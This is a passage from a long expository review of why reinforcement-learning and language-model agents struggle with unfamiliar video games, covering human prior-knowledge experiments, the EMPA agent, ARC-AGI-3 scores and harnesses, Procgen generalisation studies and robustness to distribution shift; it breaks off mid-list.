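Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge matters more than specific facts like "keys open doors". By general knowledge they mean that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. The total times fit this conclusion, but the versions that hid general knowledge also hid specific knowledge. Hiding meaning multiplied the original time by 2.4, and then concealing the objects multiplied it by a further 1.8. Hiding affordances multiplied the original time by 2.6, and then removing visual similarity multiplied it by a further 1.6. By these ratios, specific knowledge looks at least as important. The two would be hard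 to separate completely, because a recognisable key is already a distinct object.

With all the visual knowledge hidden, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because players had a 30-minute limit and those who struggled most were likely to quit.

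Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on similar versions of the small game to check whether the disguises made the screen harder for any learner. The large game was too hard for the agent. The small game's only reward came at the end, so they used an algorithm that also rewards the agent for curiosity. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference to its learning. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. The researchers think this is because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so what it learns about one ladder carries over to others that look the same.

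This is fairly good evidence that the disguises stopped people from using knowledge that the agent lacked. The evidence would be stronger with more than five training runs per version and averages that didn't leave out the failed runs. Because the agent learned each version from scratch, the fact that textures made little difference to it doesn't show that a trained agent would still play well if the textures changed. The Breakout agents that failed when the bricks changed colour suggest that it might not.

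The results suggest that people are less likely to overlook something new because they treat any distinct object as a possible goal or danger from the first frame.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, rewards were hidden in empty space, and reaching a princess ended the game. Thirty people went straight to the princess. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

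### An agent that starts with theories

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) asked how an agent could learn as fast as a person. They cite earlier work that found that people become competent at an Atari game within a few minutes, and that their progress carries over to many variations of the board. Deep RL agents that learn without a model of how the game works need tens or hundreds of hours.

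The researchers collected new data from 300 people on 90 games simpler than Atari games. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. Every object was a plain block whose colour varied from player to player, so players couldn't tell what it represented by looking at it. People generally still finished within 1,000 actions. This fits Dubey and colleagues' finding that people can manage without knowing what objects represent if they can tell which things are objects and which are alike.

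Tsividis and colleagues then built EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It works in a loop:

1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, along with any interactions between them.
2. It considers many possible theories of the game. A theory is a short program that specifies how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what wins or loses the game.
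3. It scores each theory by how well it predicts what has happened so far.
4. It sets itself goals that would teach it something, mainly to bring together types of object that it has not yet observed in contact.
5. It uses the most probable theory to simulate possible sequences of actions. It searches for one that reaches a goal, giving itself credit for subgoals and for steps towards them.
6. It acts, compares the result with its prediction, and plans again if necessary.

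Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here θ is a theory, s is the sequence of game states and a is the sequence of actions. EMPA gives every theory the same prior probability p(θ), so the theories' relative probabilities depend only on how well they predict the game states. Suppose a block moves one square to the right three times in a row. The theory that it always moves right gives these moves a probability of 1. The theory that it stays put or moves in one of four directions, all with equal probability, gives them a probability of (1/5)³, or 0.008. After three steps the first theory is therefore 125 times as probable as the second. With ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories, but a few observations can rule out most of the wrong ones.

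To compare EMPA with people and with deep RL, the researchers defined learning efficiency:

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. The median person and EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so their κ was at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN, a common variant of DQN, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the other three. Counting only those steps, its κ was 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, at least 1,500 times lower than that of the median person or EMPA.

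EMPA was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the 90 games and within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better on average. Tsividis and colleagues point out that such agents still act mostly at random during their first 1,000 actions, when people are already finishing. They included the deep RL agents to measure the gap, not as serious models of human learning.

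In Butterflies, Double DQN won four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but could not win the fifth within a million steps, because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. Across the games, it typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, while people and EMPA needed to touch them only a few times.

EMPA's success depends on the knowledge its designers built in. It assumes that objects of the same type behave alike, that things affect each other only by touching, and that a game ends when some type of object runs out. It chooses from 14 kinds of interaction, such as destroying or teleporting. These assumptions and interactions all come from the language the games are written in, so the right theory of a game, or something very close to it, was always among the candidates. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work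 in a world that matches its assumptions less well.

EMPA was given a perfect list of objects, so it also could not miss one in the way an agent that learns from pixels can. Even with this list, it failed about as often as Double DQN when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random actions. Much of its advantage therefore came from using the objects to decide what to try next.

### Games with no instructions

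EMPA's designers gave it its prior knowledge, whereas large pretrained models get theirs mostly from text, including a great deal about video games. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions for AI reasoning, released a benchmark that measures how well such models handle games that are new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private.

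The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The game waits for the player to act, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers let the games draw only on knowledge they regard as basic to human thinking: objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore resemble Dubey and colleagues' plain-block version, which removed meaning but kept objects visible.

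Every game was solved by some of the people who tried it, though not always by all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished all the levels on their first attempt.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among testers who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of testers did. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than that. Thinking does not count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A model that wins only the first two of these levels, with twice the human number of actions, gets 0.25 for each. Its score for the game is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 5%, although it won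 40% of the levels.

| Model | Date of result | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, according to the foundation's revised figures. (The first reports put the best score at 0.37%, under a slightly different scoring rule.)

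A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

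On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A typical person does not score 100% on this scale, so this result is better than "people solved 100%" might suggest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%, though it has an obvious interest in the comparison.

Astra's efficiency is measured only by its actions within the game, not by the experience it gained in training. Its Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

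Astra was new to these games, but it may have practiced on similar ones. The foundation believes that earlier models trained on many tasks like those in its first two benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Keeping the test games private does not prevent training on similar ones. The scores show that a general-purpose model can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind, but not how much of that ability comes from broad prior knowledge.

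### How two earlier models misread the games

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, when scores were still below 1%. Most often, a model identified what an action did but could not work out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two actions to turn the container the right way and reproduce the target picture.

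Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, then wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. The players in Dubey and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they assumed that the princess was the goal. Knowing about many games can therefore hurt as well as help, because an agent with no prior knowledge would not make this kind of error.

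A model could win a level and still misunderstand the game. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept using a version of that theory and never recovered.

When the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often listed the right idea among several others but did not commit to it.

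These findings describe two models that Astra has since far outscored. They also rest on what the models wrote about their reasoning, which may not have determined their moves. GPT-5.5's normal runs did not include its reasoning, so the analysts used separate runs in which they prompted it to explain itself. Other AI models did the first analysis, and a person checked the findings. The report does not give a count for each kind of error.

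### Whether perception was the bottleneck

The runs in which a model correctly described an action's effect look more like decision failures than missed-object failures. As further evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The paper concludes that neither perception of the frames nor the interface format was the limiting factor.

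One game is not enough to support such a broad conclusion. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% both with and without the Duke harness, and poor perception may have contributed. The harness also let the model write programs to extract information from earlier frames, which might have made up for poor perception.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change what a model remembers. OpenAI found that the original setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the same kind of change. Better memory would not have brought Astra so close to a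 perfect score if it had been unable to make out important objects.

Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and plans in a compact shorthand. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for moves. In one maze game, it also compared its predictions with what happened. This is much like EMPA's loop, except that Astra wrote the programs itself.

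However, these games require little perception. OpenAI notes that the model receives each frame as text, so it never has to pick an object out of a blurred or shrunken picture. It can also take as long as it needs before each move. A high score therefore does not show whether a general-purpose model watching a moving screen would notice an approaching enemy in time.

### The case that AI cannot play a new game

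In 2026, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI still cannot learn unfamiliar games as people do. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they give a different reason for each kind of system:

- Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts in the exact game they practised, and small changes in colour or position can defeat them.
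- Planning systems like those for chess need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide.
- Language models learn mainly from text, not from sequences of game states and actions, and often rely on software built for a particular game.

The first point agrees with the experiments on altered Atari games, though some agents cope with some changes. The claim about language models is less accurate now. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper as predicting "almost certain failure" when a language model meets a game it has not seen. That prediction fit the scores below 1% in the spring of 2026, but not Astra's 62.7% in September. Astra's score counts against the claim even with the Provider Adapter, because the adapter manages the model's memory and contains no strategy for any particular game.

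Togelius and colleagues also propose a much harder test, in which a system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without having trained on them, in about the time a person would need. Many of those games involve real-time action, three-dimensional scenes or goals that are hard to define. ARC-AGI-3 has no real-time action or three-dimensional scenes, and its goals are fixed, though the player has to discover them. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence.

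General-purpose models show some signs of progress on commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only what was on the screen. It also points to a demonstration in which the model beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. These are selected successes with no matched group of human beginners for comparison, and neither game requires quick reactions.

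*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes a more systematic comparison, giving models and typical human players the same playing time on a representative sample of games made for people. It describes its own version as a very small first step. A test like this that used the screen image and ran at normal speed would also show whether general-purpose models miss objects that people notice.

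## Why training produces narrow perception

A deep RL agent lacks the prior knowledge that people bring to a new game, so it has to learn during training which parts of the picture matter. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it learns too few of them. An object may never affect the reward, the training levels may be too alike, or an irrelevant part of the picture may correlate with progress. A small set of levels may also leave the agent uncertain about how a new one works. These explanations are compatible, but some have much better experimental support than others.

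### Reward as the only teacher

DQN, PPO and IMPALA adjust a network's weights to predict the return more accurately or to increase it. If detecting an object wouldn't help with either in the states the agent visits, training does nothing to encourage the network to detect that object.

Training can give a network little incentive to detect a rare object. As a simplified example, suppose an enemy appears at random in a share p of the visited states and lowers the return by d. A network that ignores the enemy can do no better than predict the average return, which adds p(1 − p)d² to its mean squared error. With d = 1, detecting the enemy reduces the error by 0.09 if it appears in 10% of states, by about 0.001 if it appears in 0.1%, and not at all if it never appears. Detection also makes no difference if something else on the screen always appears with the enemy, because the network can use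 that instead.

The two-ball version of Pong is direct evidence for this explanation, because changing only the reward changed which ball agents attended to most. The edits that blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws show that losing a detector lowers reward, but they don't show that the detector formed because of reward.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, including a version of CoinRun. To test learning when reward is almost absent, they picked one hard level from each of eight games, where an agent acting at random would almost never reach a reward. PPO's average return was 0 on all eight levels after 200 million time steps. They didn't examine what the networks detected, so this result shows only that the agents failed to learn to play. In Montezuma's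 Revenge, agents that never scored still became somewhat more human-like in what they attended to, so reward can't explain everything about a network's attention.

Even when reward is plentiful, an agent may need to perceive very little to earn it. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that received only blank pictures. In CoinRun, these agents averaged 5 points out of 10 because they got the coin in about half the levels without seeing anything, so perception can affect only the other half of the reward. But in BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, blind agents scored at most 1 out of 40.

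### Too few training levels

An agent that plays the same few levels again and again can memorise what to do in each one. The usual measure of this problem is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average return on training levels − average return on levels not used in training

In their earlier CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, of which each agent played about two million. All the levels came from the same generator, and all the agents trained with PPO for 256 million time steps. Some had the small three-layer network from the original DQN work, and others had the larger one that usually comes with IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels they completed, averaged over five runs:

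| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks performed almost perfectly in training but failed a third of new levels. For the larger network, the gap between training and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to 2 points with 4,000. The small network needed about 16,000 levels to reach a similar gap.

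More variety can even raise scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also made a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with coins scattered around each level. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored about 16 on both training and new levels. The researchers think the random mix of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum.

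These results show that variety matters, but they don't show that it works by improving perception. In a third game, RandomMazes, the agent saw a simple patch of walls, empty cells and sometimes the goal. There was very little to overlook, yet agents trained on 1,000 mazes completed 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only when agents trained on around 128,000 mazes. The agents could have detected every wall and still had trouble exploring or remembering where they had been.

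Procgen extended the experiment to all 16 games, training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfit small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, to imitate the way Atari games usually work. An agent started at the first level, moved on when it completed one and went back to the start when it failed. Agents in most games became good at the first several levels. When the researchers put levels in a random order, the agents performed so badly that they seemed to have learned almost nothing general about the game.

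Large experiments are expensive, so researchers often train agents on 200 easy levels and test them on others. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this test.

A learned model of a game can also supply variety, in addition to the game's own level generator. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts the next picture and reward, on recorded play from seven Procgen games. The agent then practised entirely inside these predictions, returning more often to starting points where it still seemed to have a lot to learn. It did better on new levels than agents trained with existing methods that learn from recordings. The method changes both the variety of experience and the order in which the agent meets it, so the result doesn't show how much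 the variety contributed.

### Does variety produce detectors for objects?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that features people can interpret, such as a buzzsaw detector, will tend to appear if and only if the training levels vary enough in the relevant respect. A network can do just as well by memorising levels that vary too little, but when they vary a lot it needs features that work in new levels. The claim that variety produces these features is looser than the claim that they require it, because variety won't produce a detector for something irrelevant to the task.

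CoinRun varies where objects are, and the clearest features were in the network layer that located objects. Each object has only a few possible appearances, however, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours. An agent may therefore recognise a buzzsaw anywhere in a level but fail to recognise one in a different colour. This could help explain why some Breakout agents failed when the bricks changed colour, though nobody has tested this.

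To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then judged how interpretable each agent's eight main features were, based on whether a feature kept picking out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the agent's estimate of success made sense. The averages are:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
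|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the estimated chance of success rose smoothly during each level, and the main features detected irrelevant background objects. This agent had apparently memorised how long each level lasted.

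The trend is clear, but it is based on rough judgements. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other judged only 8.75% interpretable. Neither knew the number of training levels, but they could sometimes guess it from how smoothly the estimates changed. They also stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

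The experiment changed the variety of training levels, so it is good evidence that variety affects the features. It doesn't show that interpretable features caused the better play. A feature that people can't interpret might still detect an enemy reliably. The experiment also didn't check whether agents with fewer interpretable features missed more objects.

Another experiment by Hilton and colleagues suggests that more visual variety is not enough. They retrained the network with randomly generated pictures for the objects, then tried to create images that would strongly activate particular features. The images were still shapeless clouds of colour. The researchers think CoinRun needs so little vision that a network can play it by detecting small patterns of pixels, and that variety may matter only relative to what the task requires.

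### Irrelevant features that track progress

A network can also learn from something on the screen that has no effect on the game but changes as the game progresses. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and score in the corner, as well as clouds and other background objects, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

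The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the score display, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they instead blacked out the display during training, the average reward on new levels rose by about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. Results varied by about 40 points between training runs. The agents still scored far less on new levels than in training, so the display was probably a small part of the problem.

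Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that an agent overfits to irrelevant parts of what it observes. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts it with overfitting to the part of the game's dynamics that an agent has explored. To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues defined a family of levels with identical rules and rewards but different pictures:

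φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of its objects, and φ_θ(s) is what the agent observes in level θ. The function f produces the part of the observation that depends on the state in the same way in every level, g_θ produces the part whose relation to the state changes from level to level, and h combines them. A policy that depends only on f earns the same return in every level, so its generalisation gap is zero.

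A made-up example shows why training may not find that policy. Let the state be a single number s, and let the best action also be s. The agent observes f = s and g = c × s, where c is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. Its policy is:

action = w₁ f + w₂ g

If the agent trains on one level with c = 1, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect play. Ordinary gradient descent, starting with both weights at 0, changes them equally and stops at 0.5 each. In a new level with c = −1, those weights give an action of 0.5s − 0.5s, which is 0 whatever the state. If the agent trains on both kinds of level, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 give perfect play in both, so the greater variety removes the shortcut even though the game's rules stay the same.

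In their main experiments, Song and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale, using a standard control problem in which an agent steers a system that follows linear rules. By default, the observation contained 100 numbers from f and 1,000 from g_θ. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though the extra layers could not represent anything new. The gap therefore depends both on which policies fit the training levels and on which of them the training process tends to reach.

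The researchers then turned the states of simulated physical tasks into pictures. Half of each picture followed the same rule in every level, and the other half was specific to the level. The three networks they compared ranked in the same order on new levels as in CoinRun. In another test, the networks saw only the level-specific half, so they could do well only by memorising. When the underlying task was a linear control problem, the small network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and the medium one could memorise 2 but not 5. The largest network, which had the most parameters and generalised best, couldn't memorise even 2.

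These experiments show that irrelevant features can cause overfitting when nothing else about the levels changes. How often this happens in ordinary games is much less certain. The most direct evidence comes from Sonic, where the effect was modest.

*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) theoretically analyzes the related case where distracting features appear during the test. It identifies the distance between the network's internal representations of the training and test pictures as the most important factor, and the paper's experiments on simulated control tasks support this. The Amidar results also fit, because the edited boards that caused the most trouble produced network activity furthest from anything in training.

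### Uncertainty about a new level

Even an agent that perceives its training levels perfectly may have learned the wrong way to act when it is unsure. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After enough practice in a few zoos, the robot can read their maps perfectly, so the best policy in training is always to follow the map. But if it reads the maps of new zoos correctly only 80% of the time, it would do better there by looking through the windows.

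The map shows everything the robot needs, but the robot may misread a new one. It could correct its mistakes by looking through the windows, but in training it gained nothing from looking. A network trained this way might never learn to recognise an otter through a window. It would then miss the otter because it had learned a policy that was perfect for the training zoos.

A second example from Ghosh and colleagues is easier to calculate. An agent has to name what is in a picture and keeps guessing until it is right. Each wrong guess costs a point. Suppose that for a new picture, the evidence from training supports three labels with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the game stops after 20 guesses:

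- An agent that always gives the most likely label loses nothing 60% of the time and 20 points otherwise, so its average return is 0.4 × −20 = −8.
- An agent that remembers its wrong guesses and works through the labels in order averages 0.3 × −1 + 0.1 × −2 = −0.5.
- An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It averages about −1.7.

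If the agent has learned the labels of the training pictures with certainty, all three policies can be perfect on those pictures, so training gives it no reason to prefer the second or third. Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this game with pictures of clothing. DQN repeated its wrong guesses and did worse on new pictures than agents that either guessed at random or eliminated labels after a first mistake, although all three did equally well in training.

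They describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that determines what happens next. "Epistemic" means that what is hidden comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The training data D are compatible with many possible versions of the game, M, each with some probability P(M | D). The expected return of policy π in the real game is the average over those versions:

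J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The agent doesn't know which version it is in, even if the screen shows everything relevant. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on this idea, stresses that there is only one real environment and that the uncertainty is only about what that environment is like. The best policy usually has to use what happened earlier in the episode, and it may take actions that would not be optimal in any one version. For example, looking through the windows would not be optimal for a robot that knew how to read the map.

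This may help explain why Cobbe and colleagues found that making agents act more randomly during CoinRun training improved their results on new levels more than several standard regularisation methods did. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can fail badly. An agent should explore where it is uncertain and act decisively where it isn't, but a fixed bonus for randomness applies equally in both cases.

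To test the idea in games, Ghosh and colleagues developed LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. A penalty pulls each policy towards a combined policy that gives weight to any action that is likely under at least one of the four. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO got worse on new mazes as training continued and ended below the untrained policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

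Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so having several policies explains only part of the improvement. The results are encouraging, but the penalty could also help simply by discouraging memorisation. The picture-guessing experiment demonstrates the mechanism more clearly, though in a game built for that purpose. It is not yet known whether this kind of uncertainty causes many of the failures in ordinary games.

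### Comparing scores with random play

The generalisation gap can be misleading on its own, because it is small both when an agent plays well everywhere and when it plays badly everywhere. It can also grow because an agent has improved on its training levels without getting worse on new ones.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should also report a random floor, the average return from choosing every action at random on the same levels. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 new levels. Keshari used the same trained networks in two ways. Under sampling, the agent picks its action at random according to the policy's probabilities. Under greedy selection, it always takes the most probable action. These are the average returns on new levels for five of the games:

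| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds and avoids falling boulders, the sampled score is 5.1 times the random floor, and the greedy score is below it. This was true in all six training runs. Someone who tested only the greedy version might conclude that the network had learned nothing that carried over to new levels. The effect is reversed in FruitBot.

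Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may keep repeating a failing action where a more random agent would eventually escape, which is the same problem as repeating a wrong label in the guessing game. He also considered the possibility that, because several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, a network might split its preference for moving left among three equivalent actions and end up with "up" as the single most probable one. Adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the greedy scores, which favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

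In Heist, the gap between returns on training levels and new levels can mislead. The player has to collect keys, open locks and reach a gem. Sampled agents completed about 29% of new levels, compared with 32% for random play. In longer runs of 25 million steps, which also used more copies of the game in parallel, the return on training levels reached 6.94, well above the random floor of 3.54 for those levels. The return on new levels was 3.00, still no better than random play. The gap had grown to 3.94 only because the agents had learned their training levels.

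Keshari also examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven chose actions by sampling when the agent learned a policy directly. In nine, the test code didn't explicitly set this rule. Six reported running averages collected during training, which mix results from several versions of the agent. The code used the same procedure for training and new levels in every case, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong.

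The study has clear limits. One independent researcher tested one algorithm on half of Procgen's games, training each of two networks three times per game. Most agents trained for only 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million for easy levels, and his CoinRun and BossFight agents were clearly weaker than those in the original Procgen study. Some of the results may therefore apply mainly to undertrained agents. The Heist result is more convincing because it persisted in the longer runs, and the original study's agents also scored close to random play on new Heist levels.

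Random play is also a low standard for testing perception, because an agent can beat it without using what is on the screen. An agent that receives blank pictures is a better comparison. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues give a score of 5 for such an agent. Keshari's sampled agents scored 5.72, which is only a little higher, though well above the random score of 3.28.

### Which explanations have been tested

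Variety in training improves performance on new levels as well as narrowing the gap between training and new levels. As researchers added CoinRun training levels, agents with the larger network went from completing 67% of new levels to 98%, while a blind agent completes only about half. The evidence for this effect is strong because researchers changed the number of training levels directly and repeated the result in many games. It is plausible that variety works by producing better object detectors, but the evidence for that is only suggestive.

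Experiments have also confirmed that reward can direct attention and that irrelevant features can cause overfitting, but the clearest evidence comes from a modified version of Pong and from artificial control problems. The explanation based on uncertainty is mathematically sound, and the guessing game demonstrates it. Ordinary games support it less strongly, partly because Heist is one of the three games in which LEEP beat PPO. Without a random agent's score for comparison, it is hard to know whether LEEP learned something that carried over to new levels or only avoided playing worse than chance.

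The level-count experiments measured whether agents succeeded, but not whether those that failed had missed something. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments and removing or moving enemies in the new levels.

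## Missed objects, distribution shift and attacks

Robustness is an agent's ability to keep performing well when something changes. An agent that misses an object lacks robustness because it doesn't respond to a change that matters. An agent can also fail by reacting to a change that doesn't matter. Training that fixes one of these problems can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### Kinds of shift

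A game has a rule for drawing the screen, rules for what happens after each action, and a rule for giving out reward. A distribution shift can come from changing any of them:

- An appearance shift changes the picture but not the game, as when the bricks in Breakout change colour.
- A dynamics shift changes what happens next, as when the opponent in Pong stops following the ball.
- A goal shift changes what earns reward. An agent trained on the two-ball version of Pong would face one if the reward moved to the other ball.

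Some shifts leave all three rules alone. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, changes only the layout of the levels.

Whether a low score indicates a perception failure depends on the kind of shift. When the goal changes in a zero-shot test, the agent usually can't tell from the screen, so a low score doesn't mean it overlooked anything. If only the game's appearance changes and the new picture shows everything the old one did, the old way of playing still works, so a drop in score must come from how the network processes the picture.

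### Average and worst-case performance

Let J_c(π) be the average return of policy π in a changed version c of the game. There are two ways to combine the results from many versions:

average performance = E[J_c(π)], with c drawn at random from the possible changes

worst-case performance = min J_c(π), over all c in a set C of allowed changes

The policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises this minimum:

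π* = arg max_π min_{c ∈ C} J_c(π)

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) treats training against disturbed pictures as a problem of this form.

Suppose one policy scores 100 in three versions of a game and 0 in a fourth, while another scores 70 in all four. The first has the higher average, 75 against 70, so it is the better choice if the four versions turn up equally often. But if an opponent can choose the version, the second is much better, because the opponent can pick the one where the first scores 0.

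The worst case also depends heavily on which changes C contains. If they include making the ball in Pong invisible, every policy may do badly, and the minimum would then not separate good policies from poor ones.

### Two opposite errors

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe two ways an image classifier can go wrong. Let D(x) be the network's answer for picture x and o(x) the right answer, as a person would judge it. Suppose the network is right about x, and someone changes x into x*:

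- **Excessive sensitivity:** the right answer stays the same, o(x*) = o(x), but the network's answer changes, D(x*) ≠ D(x).
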